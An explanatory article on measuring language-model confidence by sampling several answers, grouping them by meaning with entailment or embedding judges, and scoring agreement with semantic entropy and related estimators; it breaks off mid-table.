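# Semantic equivalence among sampled answers as a measure of a language model's confidence

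## What it means to measure a model's confidence by sampling

A language model produces fluent answers to almost any question, even when it has no good basis for them. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and researchers have looked for a separate number that indicates how far to trust it. One family of methods puts the same question to the model several times, sorts the answers by meaning, and measures how far they agree. The model counts as confident if ten answers all name Paris, and as uncertain if they name six different cities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the best-known score of this kind, semantic entropy, for question answering. "Confidence" here means how concentrated a model's outputs are and implies nothing about an inner state.

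### From token probabilities to sampled answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36.

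Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers, even when each token is likely. A twenty-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.9 scores about 0.12. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of summing them, which would be equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. They concede that this "length normalization" has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

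A sample is one answer drawn in this way. How much samples vary depends partly on temperature, a setting the experimenter chooses. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so ten samples will look the same whatever the model's original probabilities were.

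On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that higher sampling temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and that semantic entropy best separated right from wrong answers at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. They measured confidence from these samples but assessed accuracy on one extra answer, drawn at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer.

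Outside researchers often cannot make these choices. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states that requests to GPT-6 Astra must omit the temperature setting and the option to return token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. Anyone can still ask the question ten times and compare the replies, which is much of the practical appeal of scores that need only text.

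### Entropy, and why exact wording misleads it

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes y with probabilities p(y),

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. With two equally likely outcomes the entropy is 0.69, the most that two outcomes can have. At 90% and 10% it falls to 0.33, at 99% and 1% to 0.06, and when one outcome is certain it is zero. Applied to a model's answers to a fixed question, the same formula gives the predictive entropy, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats as the starting point for sampling-based estimators. Nobody can sum over every possible string of text, so in practice researchers estimate it from a handful of samples.

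Entropy computed over exact strings overstates a model's uncertainty about an answer when the model can word that answer in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, and the model is uncertain which city is correct. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over exact strings is still 0.94, because the formula counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Adding their probabilities together gives a distribution of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. Semantic entropy makes this correction for free-form answers in general by first grouping two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question.

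Farquhar and colleagues' samples from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, show that answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. When asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, the model gave the industrial sector three times, in three different sentences. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave one answer about cell movement, another about the recombination of chromosomes and a third about fats in the liver. Entropy over strings is high in both cases, although only the second is a cause for concern.

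Whether a model is wrong is also a separate question, since it depends on the world as well as on the samples. A model's answers can scatter over many meanings and still mostly be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. If it picked integers at random, it would be correct about three times in four, but its samples would hardly ever agree. The opposite case, where all the samples agree on something false, matters more in practice.

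### Confabulation and consistent error

Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answered G12C and sometimes answered G12D, a different mutation. The accompanying blog post from OATML, their research group at Oxford, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describes a test based on this definition, which is to ask again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes.

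A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample, for example because of a common misconception in its training data. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors learned from such misconceptions, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because similar symptoms can have different causes. Their method does not try to detect these other kinds of error, and resampling cannot expose an error that recurs every time.

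In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 TriviaQA questions and drew three additional answers to each. All three samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. These counts are too small to show how common such errors are, and three samples are much more likely than thirty to agree by chance. The boundary is also a matter of degree, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of ten samples falls somewhere between the two definitions.

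### Asking the model directly

The simplest sampling score is the agreement share, the fraction of samples in the largest meaning group. If six out of ten answers have the same meaning, the share is 0.6. Choosing the most frequent answer as the final one is called majority voting. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the agreement share and notes that exact string matching would make it too low on TriviaQA. String matching counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, which also inflates entropy.

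Besides agreement among samples, there are two other common measures of confidence. Verbalized confidence is the model's stated answer, usually a percentage, when asked how sure it is. It takes only one extra line of output, but it can reveal almost nothing about whether the answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask about the same fixed answers, it moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

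Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), which measures confidence without asking the model to state a number. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were usually near 50% and poorly calibrated; adding examples improved them. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to list five of the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them, so this form of P(True) also uses sampling. Repeating the question can substitute for token probabilities when a provider hides them. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no version ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

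### Two tests of a confidence score

A useful confidence score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. High entropy means uncertainty, so when entropy is the score, the right answer should have the lower value.

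By this measure, agreement among samples does not always beat the confidence a model states when asked. In the TriviaQA test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three samples, though each figure rests on only eight or nine wrong answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with 17 tasks and three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In science and engineering subjects, a single stated confidence averaged 0.738, agreement between two samples 0.666, and agreement among eight 0.755. Averaging agreement with stated confidence over two samples gave 0.802, better than either signal alone with eight. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large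 Language Models* cites earlier work that often found agreement better than stated confidence, so which one does better seems to depend on the model and the number of samples.

Discrimination is useful because it lets a system decline to answer the questions it is least sure of. Rejection accuracy at X% is the accuracy on the most confident X% of questions. In the five-answer example above, overall accuracy is 60%. Keeping the top four answers raises it to 75%, and keeping the top two raises it to 100%. Farquhar and colleagues summarise rejection accuracy across all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. They point out that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's overall accuracy. A model that is nearly always right will get a high AURAC even if its confidence score is useless.

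Calibration asks something else: of the answers with 80% confidence, are 80% correct? Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Always reporting 0.5 earns 0.25. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the report that minimises the expected penalty is exactly 0.7, and this property makes the Brier score what *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls a proper scoring rule. Unlike ECE, it also rewards discrimination.

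A score can pass one test and fail the other. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two ways of scoring them, with ECE bins 0.1 wide:

| Confidence score | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for each right answer, 0.85 for each wrong one | 1.0 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 for every answer | 0.5 | 50% on average | 0 | 0.25 |

The first score ranks answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it assigns 85% confidence to answers that are never right. The second is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from it which answers to doubt because it is the same for every answer. The first is easier to repair, since anyone with some questions whose answers are known could learn that scores below 0.9 mean "wrong" and relabel them. Relabelling the second score can't produce a ranking.

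Calibration figures are also hard to compare between models, because they depend partly on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that assign 100% confidence to every answer. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, although both express confidence in the same way. In 40 comparisons between real models, a bigger lead in accuracy tended to go with a bigger apparent lead in calibration (the correlation was −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better).

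An entropy computed from samples is not a probability, so ECE has no meaning for a score of 0.33 until someone fits a conversion. An agreement share looks like a probability, but a coarse one, because with three samples it can only be a third, two thirds or one. Del and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it depends only on the order of the scores. Kuhn and colleagues preferred it for free-form answers because a Brier score would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can compute.

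## How sampled answers are judged to mean the same thing

Semantic entropy and the agreement share are both computed from groups of answers with the same meaning. Any mistakes in sorting the raw text into these groups directly affect the score.

### Equivalence relations

Sorting answers into groups that don't overlap requires an equivalence relation, which is a relation that is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A) and transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C). If each answer is grouped with everything equivalent to it, any two groups that share a member are the same group, because symmetry and transitivity make everything in one equivalent to everything in the other. Each answer therefore belongs to exactly one group, and any member can stand for the whole group.

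Closeness in meaning, unlike sameness, is not transitive. "A few" is close to "several", and "several" is close to "many", but "a few" is not close to "many". This causes trouble later, because every practical test of whether two answers mean the same thing partly measures how close their meanings are.

Kuhn and colleagues define semantic equivalence as an equivalence relation that holds between any two sentences with the same meaning. They distinguish it from lexical equivalence (the same words) and syntactic equivalence (the same grammatical form). "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" have the same form but different meanings, while "France's capital is Paris" has the same meaning as the first sentence but a different form. Philosophers disagree about what meaning is, but Kuhn and colleagues set most of that dispute aside, arguing that a specific model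 and use leave less room for it. Applying their definition still requires a test that a computer can run.

### Testing entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues call their test, in which each answer must entail the other, bidirectional entailment. Entailment in one direction is too weak. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the second sentence leaves the day open. The algorithm runs as follows:

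1. Attach the question to every answer. "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing group. An NLI model reads the two question-and-answer texts in one order and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, then does the same in the other order.
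4. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If not, try the next group.
5. If no group matches, open a new one. Continue until no answers are left.

Suppose the question is "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" and the model gives five answers. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the run looks like this:

| New answer | Compared with | Each entails the other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
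| Charles Darwin | – | – | Opens group 1 |
| It was Darwin | Charles Darwin | Yes | Joins group 1 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | Charles Darwin | No | Opens group 2 |
| Charles Darwin wrote it | Charles Darwin | Yes | Joins group 1 |
| Thomas Huxley | Charles Darwin; Alfred Russel Wallace | No; no | Opens group 3 |

The groups have three, one and one members, so the agreement share is 0.6. Grouping the answers took five comparisons, or ten NLI model calls, whereas checking every pair would have taken ten comparisons. The method saves comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of a group, which is safe only if judged equivalence is transitive. Ten answers need between nine comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ. Most questions fall nearer the low end. In the TriviaQA experiments of Kuhn and colleagues, ten samples formed an average of 1.89 groups when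 the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the assignment as greedy: the algorithm places each answer in turn and does not revise earlier placements. The procedure has changed little since 2023. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the same type of NLI model and one representative per group. Some of its runs cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens, which could remove a difference that appears late in a long answer.

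### Choosing a judge

The original work used DeBERTa-large as its NLI model. This is a fairly small language model trained further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. To check it, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand for each of two datasets. The model's judgements matched theirs 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage (the paper's appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA). At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 judgements, because many answers were jumbles of words from the passage.

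A judge's accuracy is also higher on pairs than on groups. To put ten paraphrases in one group, the judge must get nine comparisons right. If each comparison had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all nine would be right only about half the time. Real errors probably cluster on difficult questions, so the judge should do better than this on most questions and much worse on a few.

A general-purpose model can do the same job with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues gave the judge the question and two possible answers, and asked it to use one of the three NLI labels to say whether the first answer semantically entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 over DeBERTa because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of wrong answers. In their blog post, they describe prompting a general-purpose model as the easiest option, though somewhat more expensive.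 They found that checking for shared meaning is generally much easier for a model than answering the original question, so the judge does not need to be as capable as the model under test. For longer answers, they relaxed the criterion to what they call "non-defeating" entailment.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a prompted judge, and cites an audit that found such judges about 94% accurate on short factual questions. Their most common mistake was to treat long-winded refusals to answer as different in meaning, which matters less than making the same mistake with real answers. DeBERTa's accuracy in 2023 was similar, but the test sets differ, so the two figures do not show which judge is better.

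A prompted model can sort all the answers at once instead of comparing them in pairs. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, gave GPT-5-mini all the answers to a question in one prompt and asked it to group them by clinical meaning. With this method, the grouping depends more on the instructions. The prompt told the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. These rules conflict when two answers name different penicillins, which are different drugs in the same class. The paper acknowledges that the task is "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings may be valid at different levels of detail, but argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. The study included a manual check of whether the answers in each of 50 groups belonged together, which could find answers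 wrongly grouped together but not equivalent answers left in separate groups.

In mathematics, researchers can often compare final results exactly and avoid the need for a judge of meaning.

### Grouping by distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained encoder assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two answers are judged to mean the same thing if their similarity is above a chosen threshold.

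One advantage of using an encoder is that it takes less computation than an NLI model. *HEDGE* (2025), which presents a method for questions about images, compares the two approaches. An NLI model has to process every pair of answers, whereas an encoder processes each answer once and leaves only simple arithmetic for the pairs. With 20 answers, testing all pairs in both directions takes 380 passes through the NLI model, against 20 through the encoder.

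Extra detail in one answer can also lead DeBERTa to judge two answers not equivalent. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three pairs of answers that DeBERTa judged this way. One pair is "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body", where the words "in the body" were enough to prevent entailment in one direction. The other pairs describe what happens to heated ice and what mammals have in common. The cosine similarities between the embeddings in each pair were between 0.89 and 0.97.

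This tolerance also lets through more wrong answers. Grewal and colleagues built a confidence score from the average embedding similarity of the samples and compared it with semantic entropy on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, using the best cut-off for each score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding score accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. They considered the trade-off worthwhile because the embedding score had a higher overall AUROC, but a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might disagree.

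*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to form explicit groups. It attaches the question to each answer and groups answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. In the paper's example, six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun include "It is Earth", "I think it could be Earth", "The answer is Saturn" and "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". Embeddings gave three groups, one each for Earth, Saturn and Mars. Bidirectional entailment gave five, because "The answer is Saturn" does not entail the explicit denial of Earth and a hedged answer does not entail a firm one. With each answer counted equally, the entropy is 1.01 for the three groups and 1.56 for the five.

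Across four models and four datasets, SINdex usually had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. For Llama 2 7B Chat on natural search questions, it scored 0.833 against 0.739. With 200 samples per question, it also ran 60 times faster. The higher AUROC is hard to attribute to better grouping because SINdex also changes the entropy formula, and because Abdaljalil and colleagues judged which answers were correct with the same encoder and 0.95 threshold that they used for grouping. A correct but wordy answer can therefore fall below the threshold both when compared with the other samples and when compared with the reference answer. It would then count as an error that SINdex had successfully predicted, even though the answer was correct. Abdaljalil and colleagues also warn that a fixed threshold may group too much or too little on other data, and that the method may not carry over to mathematical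 expressions or code.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of groups vary with the question. The method tries several group counts, uses one of the sampled answers as the centre of each group, and rejects any grouping that leaves answers too far from their group's centre. It then chooses among the remaining groupings by weighing how compact the groups are against how far apart they lie. A person can read the central answer to see what its group stands for.

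The method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but many of the margins were small. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.801, against 0.784 for semantic entropy, with a reported spread of 0.02 to 0.03 on each figure. The method did worse on some sets of arithmetic word problems and reading questions. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two thresholds for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC. This tuning requires questions with known answers, which entailment grouping does not need.

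The method can also miscount meanings when the answers all agree or all disagree. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, it considers only arrangements with at least two groups and fewer groups than answers. Ten samples that agree but use two wordings therefore end up in at least two groups, and ten samples that all disagree end up in at most nine. The prompt asks for answers "as briefly as possible", which probably limits the first problem.

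### Errors that inflate uncertainty and errors that hide it

When a judge separates answers that mean the same thing, the model looks less confident than it is, which causes false alarms. Grouping answers with different meanings makes the model look more confident than it is. This second mistake is more dangerous in a system meant to catch wrong answers, because the system can treat a guess as a confident answer.

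The judge can separate answers that differ only in how specific they are. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" in two samples and "1998" in a third. The judge put the year and the full date in different groups, and semantic entropy flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Plain entropy over strings, which usually performs worse than semantic entropy, classified this answer correctly. The year does not entail the full date, so the judge arguably applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not suit someone who only wanted the year.

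Farquhar and colleagues describe in their blog post a case where the system wrongly treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question "Encephalitis is an inflammation of what?" Swapping the terms would be harmless in many sentences, but the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, and that difference affects whether the answer to this question is correct. They advise anyone who plans to use the method in production to inspect real examples from their own application first.

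Extra words cause splitting more often than dates do. Comparing a short answer extracted from each sample, instead of the full text, can reduce the problem. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, did this when they used entailment grouping to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Extraction removes differences in explanation and phrasing, but it adds a step that can itself go wrong.

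When a judge's verdicts are not transitive, the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a lenient judge accepts "autumn 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but rejects "1998" and "1 October 1998" as equivalent to each other. If "1998" comes first, "autumn 1998" joins it and the full date opens a second group, because the algorithm compares it only with "1998". If "autumn 1998" comes first, both other answers match it and all three form one group. The agreement share is two thirds in the first case and 1 in the second, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.64 and zero respectively.

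Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the same answers can be grouped in more than one way. When they inspected the output, most cases looked clear-cut and they noticed no harm. This is plausible for short trivia answers, where few answers lie between two others in meaning, but less plausible for dates, quantities and explanations.

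Grouping by embeddings can also depend on order, since the pseudocode for SINdex takes the answers in turn and adds each to the first group that is close enough. *HEDGE* removes this dependence by linking every pair of answers that entail each other and then merging all answers connected by a chain of links. But in the example above, the year and the full date then always end up together, because each is linked to the answer between them. A long chain could connect answers that clearly differ.

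### Factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that these failures all occur because the judges measure the wrong relation. They divide any score of this family into an operator that compares two answers and an aggregator that combines the comparisons into one number. Most research has focused on the aggregator, while the operator has usually been an NLI model or sentence encoder built for another purpose. Earlier work had found that swapping one such judge for another made little difference. Hoche et al. argue that this was because none of the available judges tested whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, which is what the task requires.

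This relation, factual equivalence, is looser than mutual entailment but stricter than general similarity. "Charles Darwin" and "It was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" are factually equivalent as answers to who wrote the book, although the first does not entail the date. Replacing "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" in the longer sentence changes the answer but keeps nearly all the words the same.

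Hoche and colleagues tested existing judges on pairs of this kind, mostly 1,000 pairs per test. For one test they took correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact while keeping the style. For another they paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. They also compared full sentences with the bare reference answer, such as "Paris". The table gives average similarities, including those of an encoder that they trained for the purpose:

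| Pair of answers | Desired result | General sentence encoder | NLI model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, key fact changed | Low | 0.91 | – | 0.45 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | High | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The NLI figures are entailment probabilities averaged over the two directions, so they are not on the same scale as the encoders' cosine similarities. They are still surprisingly low. A long correct answer should entail the short one, and if the NLI model had always recognised this, the average would have been at least 0.5 even if it always failed in the other direction. However, the test deliberately used extreme pairs, the shortest and longest answers, so typical pairs should cause fewer errors. A related test on the language model's own internal representations gave a similarity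 of 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending.

To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues avoided labelling pairs for equivalence by hand. They drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had a second model mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. Two right answers to a question then served as an equivalent pair, and a right and a wrong answer as a different pair. They never paired two wrong answers, which may be wrong in different ways. After dropping questions without at least two right answers and one wrong one, they had 1,720 left. Each training example has an anchor a, an equivalent answer p and a different answer n, and a penalty of

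max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

where sim is cosine similarity. If the equivalent answer scores 0.8 and the different one 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2. Since all three texts answer the same question, the encoder cannot lower the penalty by recognising the topic and has to respond to the words that carry the answer.

The choice of wrong answers for training strongly affected the results. In a version that scores the similarities without forming groups, training raised the average AUROC from 0.679 to 0.759. The average was 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and 0.650 when training used only equivalent pairs. Removing the question from the encoder's input had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 0.759 to 0.742.

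Training on right answers could have taught the encoder to detect whether answers are correct instead of whether they mean the same thing. In the one example the paper gives against this, two paraphrases that name Madrid as the capital of France scored 0.980, about the same as two that name Paris (0.975). Samples that repeat the same mistake would therefore still form one group, and a consistent error would still count as confidence.

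The main experiment replaced the judge in seven existing scores and kept the rest of each method unchanged. It covered 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images, and drew 20 samples per question. AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.612 to 0.724 for discrete semantic entropy. Comparing the answers to one question was about 30 times faster, taking 0.03 to 0.04 seconds instead of 1.1 to 1.2.

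Changing only the judge is a fair way to isolate its effect, and the consistent gains are strong evidence that the choice of judge matters. The size of the gains partly reflects the test conditions. Hoche and colleagues placed no limit on the length or form of the answers, and entailment works least well on such answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with the NLI judge averaged only 0.577 in their tests, while Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 with a different model that gave short answers. The comparison also leaves out a prompted general model, the judge that Farquhar and colleagues preferred to DeBERTa. Such a judge is given the question and can be told to ignore extra detail, so its judgments may already be closer to factual equivalence than an NLI model's.

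The new judge still needs a threshold to form groups. The main results use 0.5, chosen in advance. For discrete semantic entropy, the average AUROC rose from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold tested, and was still rising there. The table above suggests why 0.5 is awkward, since answers with a changed fact average 0.45, just below it, and a sentence paired with its bare answer averages 0.57, just above it. A higher threshold separates more of the contradictions but would also split more answers that differ only in form.

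Factual equivalence also assumes that every correct answer to a question states the same fact. This is true when the question asks for the author of a book, but not for the earlier request to name a composite integer, where 4 and 6 are both correct but different, and the training method would label them as equivalent. The definition doesn't settle the BSkyB case either, because whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" state the same fact depends on how precise an answer the person wanted. A judge that compares only the fact in question will group "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" with "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1869". That is correct for a question about the author, but the resulting confidence score applies only to the name, and a reader could easily assume it covers the date too.

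## How groups of answers become an uncertainty score

A formula converts the groups of sampled answers into an uncertainty score. The best-known score is semantic entropy, but papers use that name for at least three different calculations, which can give widely different values for the same groups. All of these calculations estimate the same quantity from very few samples.

### Adding up the probability of a meaning

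The definition of semantic entropy has two steps. The probability of a meaning group c, given the question x, is the total probability of all the answers s that belong to it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

Semantic entropy is then the ordinary entropy of these group probabilities:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c

In the earlier example of "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the three strings contribute 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230 to the entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives one group with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.095, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. Merging answers can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged.

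The definition sums over every wording the model could produce, however unlikely. In practice, a researcher has perhaps ten answers and, if the provider allows it, their token probabilities, so each estimator has to approximate the sum from this limited data.

### Why group probabilities need rescaling

Length normalization averages log-probabilities instead of summing them. Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as an assumption that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. Normalization had a large effect on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are single words or short phrases.

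The averaged values are no longer probabilities, and their total can exceed one. Suppose a model gives "Paris" (one token) a probability of 0.6, "The capital of France is Paris" (say, six tokens) 0.2, and "Rome" (one token) 0.1. Length normalization leaves the one-token answers unchanged but raises the sentence from 0.2 to 0.76, the sixth root of 0.2. The Paris group now has a total of 1.36 and contributes −0.42 to the entropy, but a negative contribution makes no sense for a measure of spread.

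Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by dividing each group's value by the total over all observed groups. With length normalization, Paris becomes 0.93 and Rome 0.07, giving an entropy of 0.25. Without it, the groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11, giving an entropy of 0.35. Length normalization therefore noticeably changes the score for the same three answers.

### The 2023 and 2024 estimators

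The original estimator, from Kuhn and colleagues, averages the negative log-probability over the distinct groups:

SE ≈ −(1/m) Σ ln p(c), where m is the number of observed groups

The estimator that Farquhar and colleagues used a year later weights each group by its rescaled probability, as the definition does:

SE ≈ −Σ p′(c) ln p′(c), where p′(c) is the rescaled probability

For groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 estimator gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20, and the 2024 estimator gives 0.33. They agree when the groups are equally likely and drift apart as one group comes to dominate:

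| Group probabilities | 2023 estimator | 2024 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.06 |

The 2023 formula gives a model that is almost certain a higher uncertainty score than one split evenly between two answers, because it counts each distinct group of answers once instead of counting every draw. Averaging −ln p over random draws is a valid way to estimate entropy if every draw counts. If nine of ten draws are Paris and one is London, the average over all ten is 0.33, which is correct. Counting each group once gives London half the weight, although it made up only a tenth of the draws.

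Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, raised this objection and measured its effect. For OPT-30B, an open-weight model, weighting the groups by probability raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA, from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA, and from 0.438 to 0.864 on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences. The older estimator did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, so its errors can range from minor to severe. Published results for "semantic entropy" from 2023 and 2024 are therefore not directly comparable, even when the model and questions are the same.

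### Scores that only count samples

Discrete semantic entropy replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. In the earlier example about *On the Origin of Species*, the shares are 0.6 for Darwin and 0.2 each for Wallace and Huxley, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.95. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version for GPT-4, which did not provide token probabilities at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the version with probabilities.

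Token probabilities help most when a rare answer happens to be sampled often. If a model answers London 10% of the time but London appears in three of ten samples, the discrete score is 0.61. The estimator that uses token probabilities still gives 0.33, as long as the samples cover the main wordings. However, in a simulation with four possible answers in two groups, Aichberger and colleagues found that with few samples, using the known probabilities gave more biased estimates of the group probabilities than counting did, though the variance fell much faster as samples were added. With language models, McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly identical distributions over groups on average.

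The agreement share and the number of groups are simpler still. The agreement share ignores everything outside the largest group, and the number of groups ignores how large each group is. The table compares these scores for several ways in which ten samples might divide:

| Group sizes | Agreement share | Number of groups | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
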